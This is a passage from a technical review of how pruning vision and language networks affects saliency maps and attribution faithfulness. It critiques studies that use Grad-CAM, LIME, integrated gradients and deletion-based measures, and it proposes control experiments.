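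"Corrupted" is too strong a word for the integrated gradients and Grad-CAM maps on the ResNet-18, but it fits those from LIME and KernelSHAP, which had almost nothing in common with the originals after the first round of pruning. However, LIME and KernelSHAP depend on random samples, and Tan doesn't report how well two runs on the same dense network agree. If those runs agree just as poorly, random sampling could explain the change without any effect from pruning.

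Tan argues that the surviving weights are unchanged, so the network must still rely on the same features and the changed explanations must be wrong. This doesn't follow, because two functions can give the same output for an input and still have different slopes there, as an earlier example showed. A gradient map that changes when the slope changes describes the pruned network correctly. To show that the maps became less faithful, Tan would have to test them against the pruned network, for example by deleting pixels, as well as comparing them with the old maps.

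Rank correlation also exaggerates the damage on MNIST, where most pixels are black background, because it gives the order of those pixels as much weight as the order of the pixels in the digit. The overlap of the top-ranked pixels better reflects what a person would notice.

### Heatmaps that follow confidence

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found a much closer connection between explanations and predictions. They removed attention heads from the vision transformer ViT-B-16, without retraining, while trying to preserve its ability to recognize two breeds of corgi. At each pruning rate, they measured the cosine similarity between the LRP heatmaps of the original and pruned networks on the validation images. The correlation between the change in the heatmaps and the loss of confidence was 0.99.

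In their example, a photograph of a corgi next to a cat, the original heatmap has positive relevance on the corgi's head and some negative relevance on the cat. As their tuned LRP criterion removed more attention heads, the cat faded from the heatmap before the corgi did. Random pruning disturbed the relevance on the corgi's mouth and ears much earlier. Pruning with z-plus as the criterion preserved the heatmaps even less well than random pruning.

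This result is compatible with Tan's, because a correlation doesn't measure how fast each quantity changes. Suppose mean confidence over four pruning rates is 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, while heatmap similarity is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The correlation is exactly 1, although heatmap similarity falls 20 times as fast as confidence. Quantities that both decline steadily as pruning increases will usually be strongly correlated, whether or not one depends on the other.

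The two experiments also measure different things. Tan mainly tracks accuracy, average loss and labels, and a label can stay the same while confidence falls. Class scores can also change a lot while confidence changes little. With two classes, a probability of 99.96% corresponds to a score difference of 7.8, and halving that difference still leaves a probability of 98%. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the pixels with large attributions, while rank correlation gives every pixel equal weight. Tan also stopped pruning before performance dropped much, whereas a comparison that continues until the network fails will include maps that change along with the predictions.

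Architecture and the type of pruning might matter too, since one experiment removed heads from a transformer and the other removed weights from convolutional networks. A fair comparison would apply both similarity measures to both kinds of network. It would also correlate heatmap change with the change in class score, image by image, at a fixed pruning rate to remove the shared trend.

### Four pruning criteria on medical images

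*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of saliency maps across pruning criteria. It uses chest X-rays in 20 classes and photographs of skin lesions in eight. Both datasets are long-tailed, meaning a few classes have most of the images. The most common X-ray class has 507 times as many training images as the rarest.

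They fine-tuned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on each dataset. Then they tested four criteria for unstructured pruning at sparsities from 0% to 95% in steps of 5 points, with three random seeds, for a total of 960 configurations. Two of the criteria were weight magnitude, ranked across the whole network, and random removal. The other two, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients of the loss $L$. For a weight $\theta_i$, their scores are

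$$\text{SNIP}_i = \left|\theta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|, \qquad \text{GraSP}_i = -\theta_i\,(Hg)_i,$$

where $g$ is the vector of gradients and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. SNIP is the Taylor criterion applied to single weights, and it removes those with the lowest scores.

GraSP is instead designed to keep the gradients large so that the sparse network can learn. Setting $\theta_i$ to zero changes the squared length of the gradient by about $-2\theta_i(Hg)_i$, which is twice the GraSP score. Removing the weights with the highest scores therefore preserves or increases the gradient's length.

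The two criteria can lead to opposite choices. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 3)^2$ equals 2 when $\theta_1 = 2$ and $\theta_2 = -1$, and its gradient with respect to each weight is −2.

| Weight | SNIP score | GraSP score | Loss after removal | Gradient after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1 = 2$ | 4 | 8 | 8 | −4 |
| $\theta_2 = -1$ | 2 | −4 | 0.5 | −1 |

SNIP removes $\theta_2$, which lowers the loss, while GraSP removes $\theta_1$, which quadruples the loss but doubles the gradient. GraSP's choice makes sense only if the network is trained afterward.

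Khalid and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM maps on 500 test images per dataset. They measured stability as the overlap (intersection over union) between the top 20% of pixels in the dense network's map and the top 20% in the pruned network's map. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.11. They measured faithfulness with AOPC, dividing each fall in probability by the original probability.

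The four criteria produced distinct patterns, which were similar for both datasets and architectures:

- SNIP lost accuracy and overlap the most gradually, and its AOPC stayed fairly steady up to 95% sparsity.
- GraSP caused an immediate fall in accuracy and overlap, followed by a slower decline. Its AOPC also stayed fairly steady.
- Magnitude pruning left the maps almost unchanged at low sparsity. At high sparsity, accuracy, overlap and AOPC all collapsed.
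- Random pruning ruined all three at low sparsity.

Rare classes generally lost accuracy earlier than common ones under all four criteria, but neither overlap nor AOPC showed a consistent difference between rare and common classes. So a class's loss of accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much its explanations have changed.

### The effect of training after pruning

Khalid and colleagues conclude that gradient-based criteria preserve explanations better under heavy pruning. But they trained only some of the networks after pruning. For the gradient-based criteria, SNIP and GraSP, they computed the masks on the ImageNet network and then trained the sparse network on medical images. For magnitude and random pruning, they removed weights from networks already trained on those images and did no further training.

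They acknowledge that the differences between the two groups reflect both the criterion and the training, so the conclusion about gradient-based criteria is unsupported. A network that trains after losing 95% of its weights can adapt to their removal, much as the randomly pruned networks of Mittal and colleagues did at lower pruning rates. Separating the two effects would require training networks with magnitude and random masks in the same way as those with SNIP and GraSP masks, and pruning the already trained medical networks by SNIP without further training.

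Comparisons within each group are still fair. Among the methods followed by training, SNIP preserved accuracy and overlap better than GraSP. Neither magnitude pruning nor random removal was followed by training, and magnitude pruning did better of the two, at least until it collapsed.

The overlap scores are also hard to compare across pruning methods. At 5% sparsity, a network pruned by magnitude is almost identical to the dense network it is compared with. A network pruned by SNIP or GraSP has gone through its own training run, so its maps might differ from the dense network's even if pruning had no effect. A fair comparison again needs a second dense network.

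Tan's results suggest that training during pruning can make maps either more or less like the originals. When the small network was pruned with Optimal Brain Damage, training lowered the rank correlation for every method that had been moderately stable without it. After 10% of the parameters were removed, gradient maps had almost no correlation with the originals, and integrated gradients maps had a negative correlation. On the ResNet-18, maps from integrated gradients and Grad-CAM were slightly more stable with the same procedure than with pruning alone.

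### Do vanishing gradients explain the collapse?

To explain why the maps degrade, Khalid and colleagues examined the layer that Grad-CAM uses. They counted a gradient as near zero if its size was below 0.0001, and an activation as near zero if it was below 0.01. The table shows the percentage of near-zero gradients and activations for chest X-rays at 95% sparsity.

| Criterion | Gradients, ResNet-50 | Activations, ResNet-50 | Gradients, DenseNet-121 | Activations, DenseNet-121 |
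|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 29.2 | 58.4 | 65.5 | 14.9 |
| SNIP | 30.0 | 48.7 | 76.2 | 51.1 |
| GraSP | 76.3 | 55.7 | 93.3 | 41.7 |
| Magnitude | 100.0 | 3.4 | 99.7 | 27.8 |
| Random | 96.5 | 32.1 | 97.9 | 67.2 |

After magnitude pruning, most activations remained above the threshold, but almost all gradients were close to zero. Khalid and colleagues infer that the attribution maps fail because of the near-zero gradients, not because the feature maps are inactive.

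But small gradients alone can't change these maps, because Khalid and colleagues rescale each finished map to lie between 0 and 1. If Grad-CAM gives two feature maps weights of 2 and 1, dividing both weights by 10,000 produces the same rescaled map. The rescaled map changes only if the weights change relative to one another or the feature maps change. The GraSP results are also evidence against a simple link between gradient size and faithfulness. In DenseNet-121, 93.3% of the gradients were near zero with GraSP and 97.9% with random pruning, yet only GraSP preserved AOPC.

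A more specific explanation applies to ResNet-50. As an earlier section showed, the gradient of the class score with respect to the last feature maps is a classifier weight divided by the number of positions, here 49, so it doesn't depend on the image or on any earlier layer. A near-zero gradient therefore means a classifier weight smaller than 0.0049. Pruning without retraining can change this gradient only by deleting classifier weights.

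The results for random pruning fit this explanation closely. Deleting 95% of the classifier's weights at random would make 95% of the gradients zero. In the dense network, 29.2% of the gradients are near zero, and if the same share of the remaining 5% were too, the total would be 96.5%, which is the percentage that Khalid and colleagues report. The same calculation gives 96.4% for ResNet-50 on skin lesions, where they report 96.2%.

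So the "gradient collapse" in ResNet-50 may only reflect how many classifier weights were deleted. This assumes that Khalid and colleagues pruned the classifier, which they don't say, and that they took the gradients of the class score with respect to the last block's output. If they used the probability after the sigmoid instead, the gradients could also shrink because the probability was close to 0 or 1.

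Under magnitude pruning, a figure of 100.0% would mean that practically none of the 2,048 weights for a class survived. A single threshold for the whole network can do this to a layer whose weights are all small. The class score would be the same for every image. Grad-CAM would return a blank map, so the choice of the "top 20%" of pixels would be arbitrary. AOPC would be zero for every map, since no change to the image could affect the output. A collapse in AOPC would therefore show that the network had stopped using the image, but it wouldn't show whether Grad-CAM had become less faithful.

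Two checks would help settle the matter. One is to report how many classifier weights survive for each class and how much the class score varies between images. The other is to combine the pruned network's feature maps with the dense network's classifier weights, and the dense network's feature maps with the pruned network's classifier weights, and see which combination restores the original map.

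### Mismatched batch normalization

The activations suggest that something else may also have gone wrong. In ResNet-50, the share of activations near zero fell from 58.4% in the dense network to 3.4% after magnitude pruning, so many positions that used to be off are now on. These feature maps are very different from the originals, although Khalid and colleagues describe the activations as comparatively intact.

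*Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) describes a mechanism that could produce this. Removing weights reduces how much a unit's value varies between inputs, but batch normalization still divides by the dense network's standard deviation. The normalized values then cluster around their mean, and different images produce nearly the same activations. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance stored in the layer, $\gamma$ its learned scale and $r$ the share of the variance that survives pruning, the variance of the output falls from $\gamma^2$ to

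$$\gamma^2\,\frac{r\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = r\gamma^2.$$

When the inputs to a unit are independent, with zero mean and equal variance, $r$ is the fraction of the unit's sum of squared weights that remains after pruning. The table shows roughly how quickly the damage accumulates, giving the standard deviation as a fraction of its original value. The calculation assumes normally distributed weights, the same sparsity in each layer, and a stack of ten layers with no shortcut connections.

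| Sparsity | Magnitude, one layer | Magnitude, ten layers | Random, one layer | Random, ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.22 | Below 0.000001 |

Magnitude pruning does little harm at first because the small weights it removes contribute little variance, but the signal disappears at high sparsity. Random pruning destroys the signal at much lower sparsity. Khalid and colleagues found this pattern for both accuracy and explanations. ResNet's shortcuts carry some of the signal past the pruned layers, so the signal in a real ResNet should decline more slowly than in the table.

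*Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning across a whole network can also leave some channels with almost no variance while others in the same layer remain active. Unlike uniform shrinkage, this unevenness would change a Grad-CAM map even after the map is rescaled.

A simple test of this mechanism is to recompute the batch normalization statistics of the pruned network without changing any weights. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) did this for convolutional networks that detect attacks on connected devices, and one pass through unlabelled training data was enough. In networks whose first layer had lost too many weights, the recomputation recovered 83% to 92% of the loss caused by pruning. In one network, it reduced the number of damaged classes from 17 to one.

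If the same repair restored the Grad-CAM maps of the medical networks, outdated batch-normalization statistics would be the main cause of their collapse. The repair would make no difference if pruning had removed the classifier's weights. The test would also be useful for Tan's ResNet-18, but outdated statistics can't be the whole explanation, because Tan's small network has no batch normalization and its integrated-gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed at least as early in pruning as the ResNet-18's.

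### Turning map similarity into a score

Pachon, Renza and Ballesteros (2023), in *Is My Pruned Model Trustworthy?*, propose using map similarity to choose how much to prune. Their PE-score combines the structural similarity of the dense and pruned networks' activation maps, the overlap of those maps, and the variation in class confidence. They average the score within each class and weight the classes by their share of the dataset. Their procedure includes retraining, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of pruning alone.

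On CIFAR-10, with maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the score was above 0.87 for pruning rates up to 50%, where accuracy fell by less than 1%. At a pruning rate of 96%, accuracy fell by around 10% and the score was about 0.81. A difference of 0.06 is small for such a large loss of accuracy. The score also depends on the attribution method. For the same pruned network, Grad-CAM++ gave the highest scores and Grad-CAM the lowest, so a fixed threshold for trustworthiness would have to specify the method.

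Pachon and colleagues recommend inspecting the maps when accuracy fluctuates while the PE-score keeps falling. This helps find networks that have changed how they classify, but the score doesn't test whether either network's maps are faithful. A later metric, *Sp2PS*, adds a comparison of the maps' spectra but doesn't test faithfulness either.

### Testing the new maps directly

Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured the faithfulness of the pruned networks' own attribution maps. Their convolutional networks performed several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a scene and estimating their distance. The deletion test removed image segments in order of their Grad-CAM scores. Faithfulness was largely stable up to about 90% sparsity, although it fell earlier for some tasks with structured pruning.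 Above 90%, performance also declined sharply, so they consider the practical risk negligible. They pruned iteratively instead of in one shot. Each architecture had its own pruning method, so the study can't show which method is safest.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) found less agreement between faithfulness and accuracy in language models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, they removed up to 16 attention layers from five models and tested LIME and KernelSHAP on eight datasets, averaging over three random seeds. After they removed one layer from Mistral 7B, the words LIME ranked as most important for one set of science questions were almost the same as before. This makes it more likely that sampling noise partly caused LIME's immediate collapse in Tan's image experiments.

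Faithfulness could still change abruptly while accuracy stayed the same. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in confidence when the most important words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The table shows LIME's results for Llama-3 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
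|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |

Tropeano and colleagues suggest that falling confidence may explain part of the loss of faithfulness, since it tends to lower both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But it can't explain the result with one layer removed, where comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose. LIME evidently chose less important words for that model, even though the model's accuracy was almost unchanged. With four layers removed, both measures were close to their original values again.

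## Explanations of networks pruned and then retrained

People who deploy a pruned network usually retrain it first, and retraining can change its saliency maps too. Several studies report that moderate pruning followed by retraining makes explanations clearer or more faithful. The usual explanation is that pruning removes redundant features and leaves the network to rely on the essential ones.

### Saliency maps of lottery tickets

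Suwal and colleagues applied the lottery-ticket procedure of Frankle and Carbin to their ResNet-18 on ImageNette, ranking the weights of all layers together. They measured how concentrated the maps were with the Gini index. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, removing the most important pixels first, and summarized each curve by its AOPC.

| Weights removed | Accuracy (%) | Gradient maps | Integrated-gradients maps |
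|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2 | – | – |
| 10% | 83.1 | Most concentrated, more faithful | Faithfulness about the same |
| 20% | 84.3 | Most faithful | Most concentrated, faithfulness about the same |
| 30% | 85.6 | More faithful than at 0% | Gains begin above this level |
| 50% | 85.0 | More faithful than at 0% | Among the most faithful, but visibly noisier |
| 70% | 84.0 | More faithful than at 0% | Among the most faithful, but visibly noisier |

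Integrated gradients score best at the pruning levels where the maps look worst. On example images, removing 10% to 30% of the weights made the maps focus more sharply on the object, but removing 50% brought back background noise.

This could happen if the heavily pruned network uses the background, because a correct map of such a network would look noisy. It could also happen if the network had become more fragile, so that accuracy fell quickly whichever pixels were removed. Fragility can't easily explain the results at 20%, where the gradient maps improved and the integrated-gradients maps did not, although both came from the same network. At 50% and 70%, both methods scored better than on the dense network, so fragility remains possible there. Measuring how quickly each network's accuracy falls when random pixels are removed from the images would test this.

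The paper reports no repeated seeds or error bars, so the results at each pruning level may come from a single trained network. Accuracy falls by one point when the first 10% of the weights are pruned, then rises by 2.5 points when another 20% are pruned. Differences between training runs could produce this pattern, and could also move the peak in faithfulness from 20% to a neighbouring level.

### Traffic signs, with and without retraining

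Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, compared pruning with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. They trained VGG-16 networks on LISA and GTSRB, datasets of American and German traffic signs, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on LISA. They pruned lightly, removing about 20% of individual weights or 10% of the structures in each layer, such as filters. They pruned some networks before training and others afterwards, and tested the second group with and without 50 epochs of retraining.

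The paper concludes that pruning makes saliency maps easier to understand, but its Gini scores do not show this. The table gives the change in these scores from the ordinary VGG-16, across maps from gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

| Training | Change in Gini index, LISA | Change in Gini index, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −0.05 to −0.03 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Weights pruned before training | −0.06 to −0.04 | 0.00 |
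| Structures pruned before training | −0.25 to −0.21 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Pruned after training, retrained | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Pruned after training, not retrained | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Smaller is Better* acknowledges the flat scores but argues that the index misses a visible improvement in the maps. Its evidence for the improvement is a few example images, which the researchers judged themselves.

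The ROAD results favor pruning on LISA but not on GTSRB. On LISA, with gradient maps, every pruned VGG-16 lost accuracy faster than the ordinary network, except the one that had whole structures removed before training. With SmoothGrad, accuracy fell fastest in the networks pruned before training, although their maps were the least concentrated. On GTSRB, the gradient curves of the ordinary and pruned networks overlapped, and the paper describes the results for the other two methods as consistent with this.

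The networks that were pruned but not retrained are especially informative, because their surviving weights keep their original values. On LISA, their gradient maps also scored better than the ordinary network's, which suggests that removing weights can improve the score even without retraining. However, removing the smallest 20% of weights across the network lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 94.7%. This loss is surprisingly large if the weights are normally distributed, because the smallest 20% would then contribute only 0.4% of the sum of squares. The ordinary network in the comparison may not be the one that the researchers pruned. The GTSRB results also list two accuracies for ordinary training, 99.9% and 99.2%, which suggests that there was more than one such network.

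The ordinary ResNet-18 had an almost flat ROAD curve, which *Smaller is Better* interprets as evidence of unfaithful maps. But a network that still classifies signs correctly with most of the image's pixels removed would produce a flat curve for any map, including a correct one.

### Larger networks and several tasks

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two transformers, all trained on ImageNet. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights and then retrained the network from its current weights, repeating the full learning-rate schedule. They measured localization by the share of attribution and the share of the top pixels that fell inside an object's outline.

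In the ResNets, localization with Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients stayed level or rose as accuracy fell. Cassano and colleagues also looked for "sweet spots", where accuracy and the attribution measures improve together. They found one at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and one at 25.8% in ResNet-50, but none in ViT-B-32, one of the transformers.

Both sweet spots come early in the procedure, when the pruned network has had one or two more training schedules than the dense one, so extra training might account for the gain. Several noisy curves compared at many sparsities are also likely to rise together at some level by chance. Localization can also improve without any gain in faithfulness, particularly for guided Grad-CAM, whose maps depend little on the network's weights.

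The paper measures "human alignment" by the network's accuracy on 17 sets of distorted images, such as silhouettes, which people recognize almost perfectly. The measure doesn't involve people looking at maps. Accuracy generally fell with pruning, but it fell less in the smaller networks. ResNet-18 improved on silhouettes at pruning steps 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14. These steps are scattered, so the improvements look more like variation between runs than an effect of sparsity.

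Demetriou and colleagues found that maps of their multi-task networks could remain faithful even as the networks got worse at a task. Grad-CAM needs a class score, so for distance estimation they divided the predicted distances into five ranges and explained each range as if it were a class. The error in the distances rose steeply with sparsity, but the faithfulness of the maps was stable up to 75% sparsity.

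### What people see in the maps

In *Less is More*, Weber, Merkle and colleagues (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge Grad-CAM maps. They took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on ImageNette and removed the smallest convolutional weights in stages. Their compression rates of 2, 4, 8 and 32 remove 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 96.9% of the convolutional weights. They did not prune the fully connected layers, which hold most of VGG-16's 138 million parameters, so a compression rate of 2 removes only about 5% of the whole network.

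Weber and colleagues retrained the network until it converged after every stage of pruning. Suwal and colleagues' ImageNette paper mistakenly describes this study as lacking fine-tuning.

Three experiments collected five answers to each of 7,500 tasks, for a total of 37,500 answers. In the pilot, workers saw heatmaps from the dense network and a pruned network and chose the more reasonable heatmap. Excluding ties, 53.4% of answers favoured the network pruned at compression rate 2 over the dense network, but only 47.1% favoured the network pruned at rate 32.

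The next experiment compared the dense network and rates 2, 4 and 8 with one another, on a scale from −2 to 2. The preferences almost disappeared. The largest average difference, between the dense network and rate 8, was 0.027 in favour of pruning. Answers to the same task had a standard deviation of about 1, so an average over 2,500 answers has a standard error of at least 0.02, and none of the six differences is distinguishable from zero. Workers also agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

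The last experiment had a correct answer. Workers saw only the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and had to name the class.

| Compression rate | Convolutional weights removed | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 85.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 86.4 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 75% | 82.1 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 81.2 | 5.4 | 13.4 |
| 32 | 96.9% | 81.3 | 4.5 | 14.2 |

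Weber and colleagues infer that mild pruning works best. The gain at rate 2 is only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500, too few to support that conclusion. The fall at rate 4 is more convincing, with 94 fewer correct answers than for the dense network.

The averages hide large differences between classes. From the dense network to rate 4, people's recognition of parachutes fell from 88% to 71%, while their recognition of dogs rose from 90% to 96%. These scores measure whether the highlighted region looks like the class to a person. If a network recognizes parachutes by the sky, a faithful map will highlight the sky, and people will not recognize the parachute.

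### Concepts under pruning

In an early study, *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50 by the lottery-ticket procedure and found that this neither harmed nor improved the network's concepts until accuracy began to fall. They identified concepts with Network Dissection, which compares the places where a hidden unit is most active with the outlines of labelled objects, parts, textures and colours. A unit counts as interpretable if those places overlap enough with one of these concepts.

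Even heavy pruning preserved most of the concepts that people can recognize. The number of interpretable units did not rise, which is evidence against the idea that pruning purifies a network's features.

Suwal and colleagues report a much earlier decline in their ImageNette paper. They used CRAFT, which extracts concepts by factorizing activations. In the dense network, the most important concept for "parachute" was brightly coloured canopies against blue sky. After 30% pruning, the second most important concept was water and shoreline. At 70%, most concepts below the top one mixed parachutes with unrelated textures, text or structures. The importance of the top concept fell from 0.495 in the dense network to 0.320 at 50% pruning, then rose to 0.363 at 70%.

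These results are qualitative and cover one class. The factorization is also done anew for each network, so some of the change could appear even between two dense networks. Parachutes may be unrepresentative, since Weber and colleagues found that they were among the classes that became much harder for people to recognize after pruning. The same analysis of dogs might have shown little decline.

In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) tracked concepts in a ResNet trained on the CUB-200 bird photographs and an Inception network trained on skin lesions. At each pruning level, they estimated concept scores from the network's last hidden representation and trained a separate linear classifier to predict the class from those scores. The concepts with the largest weights in this classifier served as the explanation. For malignant lesions,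 the top three concepts were all clinically relevant at first. With 23% of the network's weights left, the top three included a typical pigment network, which is not a sign of malignancy.

Ghosh and Batmanghelich list the top three concepts for ten bird species, and counting the matches shows how quickly they changed.

| Weights remaining | Top concepts shared with the dense network |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 of 30 |
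| 72.9% | 12 of 30 |
| 23% | 6 of 30 |

The first round removed only a tenth of the weights but replaced more than a third of the concepts. Many replacements were close substitutes, such as buff underparts for a black wing in a bird that is mostly brown. When concepts are strongly correlated, refitting a linear classifier can easily move weight from one to another, even if the network has hardly changed.

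The bird network also lost accuracy, falling from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of its weights left, so it was no longer a winning ticket. The separate concept classifier was still 66% accurate, so it was right in many cases where the pruned network was wrong, and its weights can't reliably show what that network used. Grad-CAM maps of the pruned network itself did spread into the background, but this too was shown only in examples.

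In another study, cited by Cassano and colleagues, von Rad and colleagues found no significant relationship between GoogLeNet's pruning rate and a score for how interpretable its units are.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Network | Pruning | Explanation and measure | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suwal and colleagues, ImageNette | ResNet-18 | Weights, 10–70% | Gradient, integrated gradients; Gini, ROAD | More concentrated; more faithful at levels that depend on the method |
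| The same study | ResNet-18 | Weights, 10–70% | CRAFT on one class, judged by eye | Less coherent from 30% |
| Suwal and colleagues, traffic signs | VGG-16, ResNet-18 | Weights or structures, 10–20% | Three gradient methods; Gini, ROAD | Concentration flat or lower; more faithful on LISA, no clear gain on GTSRB |
| Cassano and colleagues | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | Weights, up to nearly 100% | Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients; localization | Level or higher |
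| Demetriou and colleagues | Multi-task networks | Weights or filters, 50–94% | Grad-CAM; removal of image segments | Mostly stable, lower at high structured sparsity |
| Weber and colleagues | VGG-16 | Convolutional weights, 50–97% | Grad-CAM; human preference and recognition | No clear preference; recognition lower from 75% |
| Frankle and Bau | ResNet-50 | Weights, lottery ticket | Network Dissection; interpretable units | No change until accuracy falls |
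| Ghosh and Batmanghelich | ResNet, Inception | Weights, up to 77% | Concept classifier; top concepts | Concepts change, but accuracy also falls |

### Redundant features or a different network

The results on LISA without retraining are the best evidence that removing weights can itself improve a map's faithfulness score. Most of the other gains could come from retraining, which produces a different network whose maps may happen to score better.

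*Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) gives examples of compressed networks that predict the same correct label as the original but have different attribution maps. Penalizing changes to the maps during retraining largely preserved them, including in networks that had lost whole filters. A pruned network's maps therefore depend on the retraining objective as well as on the pruning.

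Heatmaps also tend to change when performance falls. Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness*, removed filters from a VGG-16 and correlated its heatmaps with the original ones. With the HRank pruning criterion, the correlation stayed almost constant up to a pruning rate of 55%, the rate at which accuracy began to fall substantially. With two other criteria, accuracy fell from a pruning rate of 25% onward and the correlation declined steadily. They don't say whether they retrained the networks. Their heatmaps also use a method equivalent to the z-plus rule, which is insensitive to later layers, so the correlations may understate the change.

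Still, a retrained sparse network may not be entirely new. Most recognizable concepts survived heavy pruning in Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50, which suggests some continuity with the dense network. But a second dense network trained on the same data might share just as many concepts with the first.

A dense network retrained in the same way, but with no weights removed, would be a control that could distinguish between the possible explanations. For a lottery ticket, this means resetting the dense network to its initial weights and training it again with a new random order of the data. For Cassano and colleagues' procedure, it means giving the dense network the same number of extra training schedules, and for the traffic-sign networks, the same 50 extra epochs. None of the saliency-map studies in the table describes such a control.

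A further test would be to prune with a random mask, keeping the same sparsity in each layer and the same retraining. If the network's maps improve just as much, then having fewer weights matters more than which ones are removed. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Network | If removing redundant weights improves the maps | If retraining improves the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned, not retrained | Some improvement | No improvement |
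| Dense, retrained in the same way | No improvement | Same improvement |
| Random mask, retrained in the same way | Less improvement | Same improvement |

For structured pruning, researchers can also train a small network from scratch. *A Closer Look at Structured Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2018) found that smaller versions of the original network consistently outperformed pruned ones when trained this way. If their attribution maps were as faithful as those of a pruned network, the improvement in faithfulness would not depend on removing redundant features from a larger network, because the small network never had them.

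Each of these networks needs several random seeds, because two training runs can differ by themselves.

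## Comparing scores between dense and pruned networks

Claims that pruning makes explanations more faithful usually rest on running the same deletion test on the dense and pruned networks. When researchers rank methods on one network, the starting confidence and the network's response to blanked pixels are the same for every map. Pruning can change both, along with the accuracy, the predicted classes and the set of images that qualify for the test. A map can therefore score better on the pruned network without being more faithful.

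### One deletion test, several verdicts

In an invented example, deleting the highest-scoring pixels in an attribution map lowers a dense network's confidence from 0.90 to 0.30 and a pruned network's from 0.60 to 0.15. Deleting the same number of pixels at random lowers their confidence by 0.35 and 0.38, respectively.

| Measure | Dense | Pruned | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in confidence | 0.60 | 0.45 | Dense |
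| Drop as a share of initial confidence | 67% | 75% | Pruned |
| Drop beyond the random map's | 0.25 | 0.07 | Dense |
| The same, as a share of the confidence left by the random map | 45% | 32% | Dense |

The dense network has the larger raw drop partly because the pruned network's initial confidence is only 0.60, which limits how far it can fall. When the drop is divided by initial confidence, the pruned network scores higher. But random deletion already removes 63% of the pruned network's confidence, against 39% of the dense network's, so little of the pruned network's drop depends on which pixels the map selects. The last row accounts for the confidence that remains after random deletion. For the pruned network this is 0.22, so even a perfect map could add no more than 0.22 to the drop.

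### Calibration

Dividing by initial confidence doesn't correct for differences in calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Dividing all class scores by a constant, called a temperature, changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.30 becomes a fall from 0.75 to 0.40. The raw drop shrinks from 0.60 to 0.35 and the relative drop from 67% to 47%, although the network still relies on the same pixels.

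Hesse and colleagues therefore reject incremental deletion for comparing networks. Calibration can affect the attribution maps too. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) analyzes theoretically how poor calibration biases methods that query the network on altered images.

Hesse and colleagues propose a rank-based alternative. They divide each image into 16 patches, blank one patch at a time, and record the drop in the class score before the softmax. The method's score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch, which a change of temperature can't affect. Zero, random and blurred replacements ranked the methods in nearly the same order, and the random and blurred rankings had rank correlations of at least 0.96 with the zero ranking.

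They first fine-tune the network for 30 epochs on a mixture of intact images and images with one patch missing, so that blanked patches are familiar to it. This suits a pruned network that has already been retrained, provided the dense network is fine-tuned in the same way. If the network was pruned without retraining, the fine-tuning could repair the damage under study.

### Sensitivity to blanked pixels

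In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet images. A ResNet-50's predictions soon changed, even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". They then blacked out the top regions of four LIME maps: the network's own, one from a ResNet-50 trained with another seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. The predictions changed at about the same rate with all four maps.

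A vision transformer can drop patches from its input instead of blanking them. When patches were dropped, the transformer's own map changed the most predictions, while the random map and the ResNet's map changed few. The failure on the ResNet-50 therefore came largely from how pixels were removed.

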